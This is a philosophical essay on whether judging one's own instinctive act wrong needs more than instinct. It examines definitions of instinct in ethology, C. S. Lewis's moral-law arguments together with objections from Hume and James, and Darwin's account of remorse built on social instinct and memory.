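# Whether Judging One's Own Instinctive Acts Wrong Takes More Than Instinct

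## The question and its terms

Philosophers and biologists have long disagreed about where the ability to judge one's own conduct comes from, including whether instinct could be enough for it. In one example, a man and a woman are wading across a river when the water rises. The man panics, scrambles to the bank and runs. The woman drowns behind him, though she would probably have survived if he had held out a hand. Nobody taught him to panic, and he did not stop to think. That evening he judges that he acted wrongly, meaning that he ought not to have left her.

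His flight needs little explanation, since most animals flee from danger, but his judgement that it was wrong is harder to explain. The judgement might come from a second instinct, perhaps one for protecting companions, that fear had briefly overridden. It might require instinct combined with memory, or a feeling that he has learned to correct, or a rule that other people taught him. Or it might require a capacity for reflection that is not an instinct. The answer depends greatly on what "instinct" means, and writers have used the word broadly.

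### Instinct

In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin described an instinctive action as one that an animal, especially a very young one, performs without the experience a human would need. Many individuals perform it in the same way, "without their knowing for what purpose it is performed". Browne, in *Konrad Lorenz on Instinct and Phylogenetic Information*, finds five features in this description: independence from experience, innateness, a stereotyped form, presence throughout the species, and the absence of a purpose in the animal's mind. Darwin soon added that instincts are inherited and serve the animal's welfare.

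The psychologist William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), similarly defined instinct as the faculty of acting so as to bring about certain ends without foreseeing them and without having learned how. But he thought that an animal with a memory acts blindly only at first, because afterwards it has some idea of where the act leads. Likewise, the man at the river may know that running keeps people alive, but his running was still instinctive because he would have run without that knowledge.

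In the twentieth century Konrad Lorenz and Nikolaas Tinbergen, two founders of ethology (the biological study of animal behaviour), looked for instinct in what Lorenz called fixed action patterns, which are stereotyped movements that a specific stimulus sets off. When an egg rolls out of the nest, a greylag goose hooks it with her bill and draws it back. She uses the same movements every time, and other greylags do it in essentially the same way. According to *The instinct concept of the early Konrad Lorenz*, Lorenz held that experience does not make such patterns more flexible and that intelligent behaviour does not evolve out of instinctive behaviour. Almost nobody before him had believed the second claim. If he had been right, it would be harder to explain moral judgement as an outgrowth of instinct.

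There is little doubt that animals can do useful things untaught. Eibl-Eibesfeldt and Kramer (1958), in *Ethology, the Comparative Study of Animal Behavior*, recall that in the 1870s Spalding kept nestling swallows in cages too narrow for any flying movement, and that the birds flew very well at the first opportunity. Calling such behaviour innate is more controversial. In 1953 the American psychologist Daniel Lehrman objected that no behaviour is ready-made in the genes. He argued that every trait develops through a history of interactions between an organism and its surroundings, and that in every developmental process anyone had studied closely, the surroundings could prevent the normal result. He cited with approval a proposal that a chick's pecking results from its heartbeat having moved its head up and down inside the egg.

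In 1965, as Browne recounts, Lorenz conceded that it is never strictly correct to call a piece of behaviour innate. He claimed instead that the information that fits behaviour to an animal's environment can come only from natural selection or from the animal's own learning. To find out which, an experimenter has to keep the animal from the relevant lessons, but need not (and could not) keep it from all experience. If a bird that has never heard its species' song sings it correctly, the form of the song did not come from a lesson.

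Even this division has borderline cases. Mameli and Bateson (2006), in *Innateness and the sciences*, describe mallard ducklings that recognise the adult call of their species better if they have heard their own calls inside the egg. Because the two calls differ in many ways, hearing its own calls does not teach the duckling what an adult sounds like, but it does more than keep the duckling alive.

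Mameli and Bateson went through 26 proposed definitions of "innate" and found problems with all of them. Some definitions make every trait innate, because genes influence every trait, while others make none innate, because no trait depends on genes alone. They judged eight of the definitions scientifically useful, but those eight do not pick out the same traits. A trait can also be both learned and an adaptation. Ospreys go through long and complicated learning to snatch fish from the surface of the water, yet natural selection could have favoured the genes that equip them to learn it. So even if morality evolved, it does not follow that morality is an instinct. Some philosophers would drop the distinction between innate and acquired from science altogether, an option that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* reviews.

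Instinct can still be defined modestly, as a disposition to act or feel in a certain way that develops without teaching and works without the agent having to grasp its purpose. This definition doesn't mention genes, and it is compatible with everything Lehrman wanted to say about development. An impulse is a push towards an act on a particular occasion, whatever its source. The man's urge to run was an impulse that came from instinct, while a smoker's urge to reach for a cigarette comes from habit and a soldier's urge to salute comes from training.

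### The digger wasp

Philosophers usually illustrate instinct at its most mindless with a wasp. In the engineer Dean Wooldridge's 1963 version, a female *Sphex* drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it on the threshold, goes in to inspect, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. If someone moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, she brings it back to the threshold and inspects again. This once happened forty times. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but is only mechanical, and Daniel Dennett used the story for some thirty years in his writing about minds and free will.

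Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to its origin and found that retellings had left out the wasps that stopped repeating themselves. The French naturalist Henri Fabre, who devised the test and reported it in 1879, described a wasp that repeated her visit to the burrow forty times, but also a second colony of the same species whose members dragged the cricket straight in after it had been moved a few times. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tried the test on another species, and their wasp abandoned the routine after four displacements on each of two days and after seven on the last. The most systematic trial that Keijzer reports is Jane Brockmann's, from 1985. She moved the prey of 31 wasps to fifteen different positions. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times, ten broke out of the loop, five gave up searching for the prey, and four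 did not finish for various reasons. Some wasps use the seemingly pointless visit to turn round.

So insect instinct is less rigid than the story suggests, but the wasps that escaped the loop need not have judged anything. A wasp that skips the inspection after four failures has changed her behavior, and quite simple mechanisms can produce that change.

A different finding in Keijzer's history bears more directly on moral judgement. Tinbergen's student Baerends studied *Ammophila*, a digger wasp that provisions several nests over several days. She visits each nest without bringing food, and what she finds there determines how many caterpillars she brings later that day and even the next. Baerends established this by swapping in artificial plaster nests whose contents he could alter. This apparently instinctive routine includes something very like an assessment of the nest's contents. Nothing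 suggests that the wasp also assesses her own urge to provision the nest. The man at the river makes that second kind of assessment when he condemns his flight.

### Judging an act wrong

Several other things can happen to an impulse that look like a judgement from outside, and sometimes from inside as well.

Inhibition is the stopping of an impulse, and it need not involve judgement. If a loud crack from the bank had startled the man so that he froze in the water, his impulse would have been inhibited even if he had made no judgement about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Normativity* (2026) points out that chimpanzees can inhibit their impulses and foresee many of the effects of what they do. Whether they can also ask if they should act on an impulse is a further question, and philosophers have traditionally answered no.

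An agent may also find an act unpleasant without judging it wrong. A medical student may hate making her first incision and still be sure that it is right to make it. In a 1964 experiment cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, rhesus monkeys went without food once they had learned that taking it gave another monkey an electric shock. They may have cared about the other monkey, or they may have found its reaction harder to bear than hunger. The second explanation doesn't require sympathy, and neither requires the monkeys to think that eating would be *wrong*.

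Regretting a result is also different from judging one's act wrong. A careful driver who hits a child that ran into the road may wish for the rest of his life that it had not happened, without believing he did anything wrong. The man at the river might have condemned himself even if the woman had got out unaided and there had been no bad result to regret.

To judge an act wrong is to think that one ought not to do it. Distress and regret often accompany the judgement, and sometimes it stops the act. But someone may also judge that he is doing wrong, feel little, and carry on. This makes behavioural evidence hard to interpret. If an animal holds back, shows distress or avoids the situation next time, that is evidence of inhibition, aversion or learning. To show that the animal also judged its act wrong, an experiment would have to rule out the possibility that inhibition, aversion and learning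 fully explain the behaviour.

The question also concerns the judgement of the one who acts, not that of an observer. The same encyclopedia entry retells an incident among wild chimpanzees in which a former alpha male, Duane, tried repeatedly to lead a female called Lola away from the group. When she did not follow, he beat her and threw her out of a tree, and she died of her injuries. Human readers may well agree that this was wrong, but their agreement is not evidence of whether Duane could think so.

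The timing of the judgement also matters. During the act, the judgement competes with the fear, and a sceptic can suspect that "judgement" is only a flattering name for a second impulse. By evening the fear has gone and there is no longer anything to stop. The man is now assessing an act he remembers, so a judgement after the fact needs at least memory, and Darwin built his account of remorse on that point. But the result is also known and vivid by then, and regret over a death can easily pass for a judgement about the conduct that led to it.

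The last ambiguous term is "moral". In the descriptive sense, a morality is a code that a person or group lives by, or a psychological capacity that people have, whether or not the code is any good. In the normative sense, morality is what people ought to do. The question of what the man needs in order to judge his act wrong uses the descriptive sense, because he could be mistaken (perhaps the current would have taken them both) and would still have made the judgement.

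The two senses are not entirely separate, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* notes that if there are moral truths which people can know, then some people may believe an act is wrong because they have grasped that it is. A causal explanation that mentioned only evolved feelings would then be incomplete. Philosophers still dispute whether there are such truths, so a scientist who assumes there are none when explaining moral judgement is taking a side in that dispute.

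### The central argument

With these terms in place, the case for thinking that the judgement takes more than instinct is short. C. S. Lewis gave a well-known version of it, and in outline it runs:

1. To judge an impulse wrong is to assess it by a standard.
2. An instinct only pushes towards an act and assesses nothing.
3. So the judgement needs something besides instinct.

The first premise is nearly true by definition. Someone who thinks an act ought not to be done must have some idea, however inarticulate, of what ought to be done.

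The argument depends mainly on the second premise, which is too strong as stated, since *Ammophila* checks her nests by instinct. A defender can instead claim only that no instinct assesses *impulses*. This is much more plausible, but it no longer follows from the definition of instinct. An instinct may be a disposition to feel as well as to act, so the definition allows for an untaught tendency to feel disapproval of one's own past conduct. A separate argument is needed to show that no such tendency exists, or that it would not amount to a judgement.

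The conclusion has a problem too, because "something besides instinct" can mean at least three things.

"More than instinct" may mean something different in kind from instinct. Christine Korsgaard, a contemporary follower of Kant, holds that morality requires what she calls normative self-government, the capacity to be moved to act by the thought that one ought to. A creature with this capacity can stand back from a motive and ask whether to act on it. On such a view, no number of instincts, even combined with memory, amounts to this capacity.

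It may instead mean that the judgement is built from instincts and general abilities such as memory, foresight and language, none of which is specifically moral. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on evolution, some researchers regard moral judgement as a by-product of intellectual capacities that natural selection favoured for other reasons. On this account, the man on the bank can judge his flight because he can remember and compare, and because some of what he compares matters to him.

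Finally, it may mean only a different instinct from the one under judgement. The man's fear would not lead him to condemn desertion, but a separate, untaught disposition might. According to the same entry, the most common view is that the capacity for moral judgement is an adaptation. That view can sound like this reading, but it is a weaker claim. The osprey's fishing may be an adaptation even though the osprey has to learn it. And even if natural selection produced the capacity for moral judgement, people might still work out the content of particular judgements for themselves, much as they do in physics.

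Someone who favours the third reading has to reject the second premise, and a single instinct that assesses impulses would be enough to refute it. The other two readings are compatible with the premises. A Korsgaardian can accept the premises and add that parts which assess nothing could never make up a whole that does. Someone who thinks the judgement is built from instincts and memory can also accept them but deny that addition, since a clock tells the time although no single wheel in it does. So even a sound version of the argument would not settle that disagreement.

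## The argument that what judges instincts cannot be an instinct

C. S. Lewis, a literary scholar and Christian writer, made his case in BBC radio talks during the Second World War. Some listeners wrote to ask whether what he called the Moral Law was simply the herd instinct, which had developed like all our other instincts. In *Mere Christianity*, the book that grew out of the talks, Lewis (1952) replied that people may well have a herd instinct that makes them want to help each other. But he thought wanting to help was quite different from feeling that one ought to help, whether one wants to or not.

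He gave three arguments for this, using the example of someone who hears a man in danger cry for help. Throughout, he treated being prompted by instinct as feeling a strong desire to act in a certain way, so he drew little distinction between an instinct and the impulse it produces.

### The judge between two impulses

The best-known argument runs:

1. Someone who hears the cry feels a desire to help and a desire to keep out of danger.
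2. He also finds in himself something that judges between them, because he thinks he ought to follow the desire to help and suppress the desire to run.
3. What judges between two impulses cannot be either of them.
4. So what judges is neither the desire to help nor the desire to keep out of danger.
5. So it is not an instinct.

Lewis explained step 3 by comparing the instincts to piano keys and the Moral Law to a sheet of music. The sheet shows the pianist which note to play at a given moment, and it is not itself one of the keys.

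Step 4 follows from the steps before it, but step 5 does not follow from step 4. Lewis has excluded only two instincts, and a third, such as an untaught unease about abandoning people, might decide between them. Untaught reactions can regulate one another. For example, nausea can suppress a hungry man's appetite, and it is still instinctive when it does. Michael Ruse and E. O. Wilson, whom Patheos' *On God, the Moral Law, and Losing Your Mind* criticises on Lewis's behalf, held that evolution has disposed people to favour some actions over others.

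Even Lewis's defenders find it hard to distinguish the judge from the impulses. Pints with Jack's *A Clue to the Meaning of the Universe* (2023), which largely endorses his argument, calls the judge "a third impulse" and in the next sentence denies that it is an instinct like the other two.

Lewis's comparison with sheet music doesn't fill the gap in his argument either. A music box plays a tune without sheet music, using pins on a turning cylinder to pluck the right notes in the right order. The pins are not notes, so Lewis is right that something other than the notes selects them, but the pins and the notes belong to the same mechanism. The comparison also leaves out motivation, since a pianist has to read the score and want to play what is written. If the Moral Law is like a score, Lewis still has to explain what moves anyone to follow it.

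In *The Abolition of Man*, Lewis gave a stronger version of the argument. He imagined someone who bases all values on instinct, and asked why anybody *ought* to obey an instinct. If the answer is that a higher instinct directs us to, the same question arises about the higher instinct, and so on without end. Letting one instinct, such as an instinct to preserve the species, overrule the rest doesn't help either. Our instincts conflict, and if we use one of them to settle the conflict in its own favour, we let a party to the dispute act as its judge, which Lewis wrote would make the decision worthless.

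That last clause changes the argument. Lewis now allows that an instinct might do the deciding, but objects that its decision would lack what Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop and philosopher, called authority. This objection leaves open what happens in someone's mind. A third instinct could still lead the man at the river to condemn his flight, even if it has no authority to settle the matter.

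One might object that the regress threatens any judge of instincts, since we can also ask why we ought to obey reason. Lewis accepted that justification has to stop somewhere, and he thought it stopped at practical principles such as the duty to do good to others, which he regarded as premises that cannot be proved and do not need to be. A defender of instinct cannot easily give the same answer, because "I have an impulse to do this" only states a fact, and Lewis held that no practical conclusion follows from facts alone.

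### Siding with the weaker impulse

Lewis's next argument concerns strength:

1. If two instincts conflict in a creature's mind, and there is nothing else in its mind, the stronger must win.
2. When people are most conscious of the Moral Law, it usually favours the weaker impulse.
3. People sometimes do what it favours.
4. So something besides the two instincts is at work in them.

Lewis left step 3 unstated, but he needs it. If the weaker impulse always lost, nothing would be left for a judge to explain.

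The argument uses "stronger" in two senses. In step 1 it has to mean "more effective in producing action", because otherwise the stronger impulse would not have to win. In step 2 it means something like "more intensely felt", since Lewis's evidence is that you probably want to be safe much more than you want to help the drowning man. If a faintly felt impulse can still be effective, the weaker one in step 2 may win without help.

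The argument also assumes that the impulses' strengths stay fixed during the conflict, but they can change. A man's fear may drop within seconds when he notices that the water is only waist-deep, and his concern may rise when he recognises the voice. The impulse that was weaker when he heard the cry may be the stronger one by the time he moves.

William James took the experience behind this argument seriously. In his chapter on the will, which the website Classics in the History of Psychology reproduces, he observed that people who act well against temptation speak of conquering their impulses, whereas drunkards and cowards never speak of conquering their sobriety or their courage. He therefore described moral action, as it appears to the person acting, as action in the line of the greatest resistance. He wrote I for the ideal impulse, P for the propensity that opposes it and E for effort:

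I < P, but I + E > P.

In James's account, the ideal impulse is too weak to win by itself, and effort (E) makes up the difference. The effort does not seem to be part of the ideal impulse, he added, and we seem able to make more or less of it as we please. Lewis's Moral Law fits into the place of E. But James described these features of effort as impressions, and in that passage he put off the question of whether they were true.

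In *An Introduction to Social Psychology*, William McDougall, a British psychologist who made instinct the basis of social life, tried to explain the effort without any new kind of force. He argued that strivings can be arranged on a scale from the simplest appetite to hard moral choice, with each type only slightly different from its neighbours. If moral effort involved a special ingredient, there ought to be a sharp line somewhere on the scale, and he found none. He thought that in an act of will, unlike other strivings, a person's idea of himself supports the weaker motive. The absence of a sharp line is not conclusive, since a new ingredient might enter in very small amounts. Still, McDougall shows that someone can accept James's inequality and deny that E stands for anything outside the ordinary interaction of impulses.

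Lewis also noted that we often feel a duty to make the right impulse stronger than it naturally is, by stirring our imagination and pity. He argued that someone who does this is clearly not acting from instinct.

A case that James quotes at length makes this less clear. The Italian poet Vittorio Alfieri wanted to free himself from a woman whom he alternately loved and disliked. He told a friend of his decision and, as a pledge, sent him a long tress of his own red hair, which he had cut off so that he couldn't decently go out. He had himself tied to a chair, with the cords hidden under a large cloak. Finally, he dressed as Apollo and sang bad verses at the theatre, because he thought shame would best keep him from renewing an attachment he had publicly ridiculed.

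Alfieri deliberately strengthened one motive, shame, to defeat another. This took foresight and a good knowledge of his own weaknesses, so he was certainly using more than instinct. It is harder to tell whether he also needed something apart from his passions to judge them. He wrote that he had become contemptible in his own eyes, which may be a judgement on his conduct or one more painful feeling that he wanted to end. Lewis can fairly say that nobody rouses an instinct by means of that same instinct, but this doesn't rule out another passion behind the effort.

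### No impulse is always right

Lewis's remaining argument is that we cannot find an instinct that fits the job:

1. If the Moral Law were one of our instincts, we could point to some impulse that always agreed with right conduct.
2. There is no such impulse, because every impulse is sometimes one that we ought to suppress.
3. So the Moral Law is not one of our instincts.

The second premise is plausible. A mother's love for her own children can make her unfair to other people's, and a soldier may have a duty to encourage his fighting instinct. Lewis again compared instincts to piano notes, any of which is right at one moment and wrong at another.

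But he concluded that the Moral Law is not any one instinct *or set of instincts*, and his premises support only the claim that it is not any one instinct. No single note on a piano is always right, yet a mechanism that plays different notes at different moments can play the whole tune correctly. Likewise, several instincts might each respond to circumstances and hold each other in check, so that together they usually produced decent conduct although none was reliable alone.

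The first premise also confuses a standard with a person's ability to apply it. The standard of right conduct may never be wrong, but the man's judgement by the river can be, and so can anyone's conscience. If he could judge only with something infallible, he couldn't judge with his reason either, since people often reason badly. We judge distances by sight, even though we sometimes get them wrong. So even if Lewis is right that no instinct could *be* the moral law, an instinct might still be how someone recognises, imperfectly, that he has broken it.

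### Hume and James on what can stop an impulse

The objections so far show only that Lewis's arguments have gaps. The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave a reason to think that only another impulse could do what Lewis wanted his third thing to do.

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume attacked the idea that a virtuous person is one whose reason defeats his passions. Mattey, in a commentary on that section, traces the idea back at least to Plato's *Republic* and says its most prominent advocates were Stoics. Hume's argument against it has two stages.

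Hume first argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. Reasoning either compares ideas, as in mathematics, or traces causes and effects. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts and go to market, and without a desire like that, the total would not move him to act. Knowing that one thing causes another can't move us either if we are indifferent to both.

Hume then argued that reason alone cannot stop anyone from acting. He wrote that "nothing can oppose or retard the impulse of passion, but a contrary impulse," and he reasoned that any impulse able to hold back a passion could also produce an action on its own. Since reason can't produce an action, it can't supply such an impulse.

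If Lewis's third thing can hold back the desire to run, it is itself an impulse of some sort. If it isn't an impulse, the man will run regardless of what it judges.

Hume also thought that people believe in a judge above the passions because they mistake calm passions for reason. Calm passions, like reasoning, produce little commotion, and we know them more by their effects than by how they feel. Hume divided them into a general appetite for good and certain instincts "originally implanted in our natures", including benevolence, resentment, the love of life and kindness to children. He thought that what we call strength of mind is the prevalence of the calm passions over the violent ones. This is also a good reply to the argument about the weaker impulse, because benevolence may feel much fainter than terror and still move the man to act.

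In *The Principles of Psychology*, James reached the same conclusion from biology. He wrote that reason by itself cannot inhibit an impulse, and that only an opposing impulse can neutralise one. But he gave reason an important indirect role, because an inference can excite the imagination, which can set loose the opposing impulse.

In his example, a boy sees a fat toad and, especially if other boys are with him, has an impulse to smash it with a stone. He does so, but something about the dying toad's clasped hands suggests to him that the act was mean, or reminds him of sayings he has heard about animals suffering as he does. The next time he meets a toad, the memory prompts him to be kind, and he may even defend it against other boys. His instinctive impulse has met a contrary one, aroused by experience and thought, rather than being overruled by a separate faculty.

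This account is persuasive about how the boy comes to spare the toad, but less complete about how he comes to disapprove of what he did. James describes what goes through the boy's mind in two ways that are not equivalent. Being reminded that toads suffer could arouse pity without any judgement, but seeing the *meanness* of the act is already close to seeing that it was wrong, and James doesn't explain where that thought came from.

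Hume's argument also depends on a narrow meaning of "reason", which covers only the discovery of relations between ideas and of causes and effects. Lewis partly agreed with him. He too thought that "this will cost you your life" cannot lead by itself to "do not do this", and he wrote that it also needs a felt desire or an acknowledged duty. Hume recognises only the desire. Lewis even conceded that without trained emotions the intellect is powerless against the body, and that no syllogism will keep a soldier at his post in the third hour of a bombardment. So he could grant Hume and James almost everything they say about what overpowers fear. But he could not grant that acknowledging a duty is merely having one more desire. Hume's definition of reason leaves out the possibility that it is something more, without refuting it.

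### A conflict with no judge

An example with invented numbers shows how far the account in terms of impulses can go. Suppose that a man in a flooded river feels fear at a strength of 8 and concern for another person at 5, and that how much each feeling affects his movements depends on his circumstances. His fear has its full effect while his footing is unsteady and half that effect once he stands on firm gravel. His concern has its ordinary effect when the other person is a stranger out of reach, and one and a half times that effect when she is a companion within reach. He was born with these tendencies and knows nothing about them.

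| Circumstances | Fear | Concern | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteady footing, stranger out of reach | 8 × 1 = 8 | 5 × 1 = 5 | Runs |
| Unsteady footing, companion within reach | 8 × 1 = 8 | 5 × 1.5 = 7.5 | Runs |
| Firm footing, companion within reach | 8 × 0.5 = 4 | 5 × 1.5 = 7.5 | Holds out a hand |

He feels more fear than concern in all three cases, yet in the last one he helps. The less intense impulse wins there without his consulting a rule or comparing his motives, and neither impulse wins every time. James thought that animals work somewhat like this. Because the same kind of object may be food on one occasion and bait on another, he wrote, nature implants contrary impulses in the higher animals, such as greed and suspicion, and slight differences in the circumstances decide between them. Such an animal seems to hesitate and choose because its many instincts block one another.

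Lewis might answer that the multipliers are the judge, since they determine which impulse prevails and are neither of the impulses themselves. But they determine it only in the way that a pair of scales tips toward the heavier of two parcels. The man need not have any thought about which impulse deserves to win.

For the same reason, the example leaves out what Lewis cared about most. The man in the original story matches the middle row. His fear came to 8, his concern to 7.5, and he ran. The numbers fully explain why he ran, but that evening he thought the 7.5 *should* have prevailed, and nothing in the table corresponds to that thought. A larger table wouldn't help. If we added a dread of disgrace with a strength of 2 to the side of his concern, he would have stayed and helped, by 9.5 to 8. We would then have explained a different action, still without mentioning what he ought to do. Lewis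 saw this in *The Abolition of Man*. He argued that when we call an instinct the deepest or most basic, we either record how strong and widespread it is, from which nothing follows about what to do, or slip in a value judgement that didn't come from the instinct.

A follower of Hume can reply that the man's thought that evening is itself a feeling, a calm disapproval that he mistakes for something more than a feeling. This could well be partly true, but it creates a difficulty for Hume. He held that a passion represents nothing and therefore can't be true or false. At most it can rest on a false belief, in which case it fades when we discover the mistake. So Hume can explain why the man might stop condemning himself on learning that the current would have taken them both. But suppose the man has all the facts and still wonders whether a few seconds of panic deserve condemnation. He seems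 to be asking whether his disapproval is correct, and a feeling that represents nothing can't be correct. Hume would need to say more about moral feeling than he does in his account of motivation.

It may be fairer to read Lewis as offering an explanation than a proof. In *A Formal Analysis of the Logical Form of C.S. Lewis's Moral Argument*, Lowder reconstructs him as arguing that the herd instinct and social convention each explain our moral thinking badly, while a real moral law explains it well, so there probably is such a law. (Lewis then inferred that the law came from a mind behind the universe, a step Lowder rejects.) On this reading, Lewis need only show that instinct is a poor explanation, so it matters much less that a third instinct remains logically possible. But he then has to compare the moral law with its best rivals and consider how likely each was to begin with, which Lowder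 notes he did not do.

The philosopher John Beversluis complained that Lewis had ignored one of the best rival theories, Hume's view that morality rests on sentiments nearly all human beings share. Pints with Jack answers that such a theory may explain where moral feelings come from but gives no reason why we ought to follow them. It may be fair to expect a theory of ethics to give such a reason, but an explanation of the man's judgement doesn't have to, because he could have made that judgement even if he was mistaken.

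## Darwin's account: social instinct, memory and remorse

Seventy years before Lewis's broadcasts, Charles Darwin tried to explain the man's judgement through a combination of instinct and memory. In *The Descent of Man* (1871, revised 1874), he asked why a man should feel that he ought to obey one instinctive desire rather than another. His leading example closely resembles the man at the river. He asked why someone bitterly regrets having given way to a strong sense of self-preservation instead of risking his life to save a fellow creature.

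Darwin would have agreed with Lewis that conscience often sides with the weaker impulse. He used "social instincts" to mean inherited tendencies to enjoy company, feel sympathy and help members of one's group. He denied that these are stronger in human beings than hunger, lust, vengeance or the instinct of self-preservation. If only strength mattered, a man who ran from danger would have nothing to regret. So Darwin looked for another difference between the instincts and settled on how long they last.

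### A brief impulse and a lasting one

Darwin's main proposition was that any animal with well-marked social instincts would inevitably acquire a conscience once its intellect had developed as far as ours, or nearly as far. First, the animal must have social instincts, like those of an old male baboon that came back down a mountain, facing a pack of dogs, to fetch a young one the troop had left behind. Second, it must keep remembering its past actions and the motives for them. Third, once it has language, the members of its group can tell one another how each ought to behave, and sympathy makes each of them care what the others think. Fourth, habit strengthens both the social instincts and obedience to the group.

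Memory does most of the work in explaining remorse. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A thwarted instinct causes dissatisfaction for as long as the animal still feels its pull.
2. People feel the social instincts almost all the time, but they feel fear, hunger and similar impulses only on occasion, and afterwards can recall them only faintly.
3. People cannot help remembering what they did and why.
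4. So someone who remembers saving himself at another person's expense compares a faint impression of fear with a sympathy that he still feels.
5. The comparison leaves him dissatisfied, and if the dissatisfaction is strong enough, it is remorse.
6. He therefore resolves, more or less firmly, to act differently in future.

In the earlier example with invented numbers, the man's fear was 8 and his concern for his companion was 7.5, so he ran. By evening he is safe, and the fear he remembers might be only 1, while his concern for her is still around 7. On Darwin's account, he regrets running because he now compares the two feelings at these later strengths. This account improves on the table, which covered only his flight.

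Darwin supported the first step with examples from animals. Migratory birds are miserable if someone stops them from migrating, and the naturalist Audubon described a pinioned goose, unable to fly, that set out on foot at the proper season for a journey of probably more than a thousand miles. Darwin did not think that every instinct works through pleasure or pain. A caged squirrel pats nuts that it cannot eat, as if to bury them, and probably does so from neither. But he thought that if anything abruptly checks even a blind habit, a vague dissatisfaction generally follows. That seems right about people, at least, who can feel it when they reach for a light switch that is no longer there.

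The second step is more open to doubt. It fits hunger, which is hard to recall vividly after a meal, and fear, which people feel only in the presence of danger. Darwin remarked that many cowards have thought themselves brave until they met an enemy face to face. The desire for someone else's property was harder for him to explain, because it can last as long as any other desire. He answered that the satisfaction of owning a thing is usually weaker than the desire for it, so that many thieves have wondered afterwards why they stole. He may be right, but a thief can wonder why he stole without admitting that it was wrong.

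Darwin held that remorse depends partly on sympathy for the victim, but that its strength often depends still more on what other people think. He mentioned the burning shame people can feel years after a trifling breach of etiquette. He also told a story from a Dr Landor, a magistrate in Western Australia. An Aboriginal man on Landor's farm had lost a wife to disease and said that duty to her required him to kill a woman of a distant tribe. Landor threatened him with prison for life. The man stayed for some months, grew very thin, and complained he could not rest or eat because his wife's spirit was haunting him. Eventually he disappeared for more than a year and came back in good health, and his other wife told Landor that he had killed a woman.

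Darwin called this remorse. The story is second-hand, and a man who believes a spirit is haunting him may be frightened rather than remorseful. But if Darwin was right, the man can't have been suffering out of sympathy for a victim, since he was tormented because he had not killed anyone. He had learned the rule from his people, and the social instincts contributed at most his concern for how they would judge him.

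Darwin expected that, through habit, a man's desires would eventually yield to his social sympathies without a struggle. He thought children could probably inherit such habits of self-command. Biologists have since given up the idea that offspring inherit habits their parents acquired in life, but Darwin's explanation of remorse does not depend on it.

### The swallow

Darwin used the swallow to show how little he needed to add to an animal to give it remorse. Swallows, house martins and swifts often desert their late broods when it is time to migrate. An observer named Blackwall examined thirty-six nests in late autumn over two years and found dead young in twelve, eggs about to hatch in five, and less developed eggs in three.

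Darwin supposed that while a mother swallow is feeding her nestlings or sitting over them, her maternal instinct is probably stronger than her urge to migrate. But the urge to migrate acts on her all day long, and at some moment when her young are out of sight, she flies away. That urge stops at the end of the journey. Darwin wrote "what an agony of remorse the bird would feel" if her mind were so active that she could not keep out the image of her young dying of cold and hunger in the north.

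Darwin gave the swallow only a mind that could not stop bringing back the image of her young. He added no new motive, no rule against desertion and no disapproving neighbours. A small change to the story suggests that this is too little to explain remorse. If a gale carried a second swallow out to sea while she was struggling to get back to her nest, she would land with the same image in her mind and the same unsatisfied maternal instinct. She would be in agony too, but she would have no cause for remorse, since she deserted nobody. Darwin's addition explains the grief that both birds would feel. To feel remorse, the first bird would also have to remember her departure as something she *did*.

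Darwin has a partial answer. In his general account, the mind recalls past motives as well as past events. The deserter could remember an urge to fly that now seems feeble beside her feeling for her young, whereas the bird in the gale had no contrary motive to remember. This distinguishes the two birds, but it doesn't explain how the deserter would get from noticing that the urge now seems feeble to thinking that she ought not to have acted on it.

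Darwin also wrote that man, because his mind is so active, "cannot avoid reflection", meaning that past impressions keep passing through people's minds whether they like it or not. In a more demanding sense, a person reflects when he thinks about his own impulse and asks whether to act on it. The swallow in Darwin's story only has images pass through her mind against her will, and he never describes her asking that question.

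### Moral beings and Newfoundland dogs

Darwin thought people could act morally without deliberating. He described men, and even boys, who had never before risked their lives for anyone but plunged into a torrent to save a drowning stranger, too quickly to reflect. He thought they had the same motive as a little American monkey at the Zoological Gardens that saved its keeper by attacking a baboon it dreaded. Yet he counted the human rescues as moral, but not the monkey's or that of a Newfoundland dog that drags a child out of the water.

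His reason was that we cannot draw a clear line between impulsive good acts and deliberate ones. Deliberation alone can't make an act moral, because animals also hesitate between opposed instincts when their young are in danger, and nobody calls their conduct moral. A lack of deliberation can't disqualify an act either, because people eventually do without thought what they have done very often. Since we cannot sort actions by their motives, Darwin argued, we call all actions of a certain class moral if a moral being performs them. He defined a moral being as one who can compare his past and future actions or motives and approve or disapprove of them. He saw no reason to think that any of the lower animals could do this.

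The swimmer gets a title that the dog can't have, though both did the same thing from the same motive, because he can look back on his impulse. If he has small children at home, he may decide that the plunge was reckless and try to hold himself back another time. On Darwin's view of dogs, the Newfoundland cannot judge its own plunge. Yet Darwin did not think less of an act because it was impulsive. In an 1880 letter held by the Darwin Correspondence Project, he maintained that a man who jumps into a river without a second's reflection deserves more honour than one who acts deliberately and is aware that the sacrifice gives him some satisfaction.

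Darwin was less consistent about dogs. Earlier in the chapter he agreed with the naturalist Louis Agassiz that they have something very like a conscience, since they refrain from stealing food when their master is away. In a letter to his cousin Hensleigh Wedgwood, he imagined a good pointer that rushes at a hare, then is dissatisfied with himself and regrets what he did. But a dog that leaves food alone may be showing only inhibition, and the pointer's regret is Darwin's supposition, so these examples give little reason to revise his definition to include dogs.

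Darwin belongs with those who think that moral judgement is built from instincts and general abilities. He thought that a conscience would follow "inevitably" from the combination, so natural selection had to favour only sympathy and intelligence, not moral judgement as well. He also wrote that man "differs profoundly" from the lower animals in regretting that he followed one impulse rather than another, and in feeling that he ought to regret it. But a few pages later he insisted that the mental difference between man and the higher animals is one of degree and not of kind.

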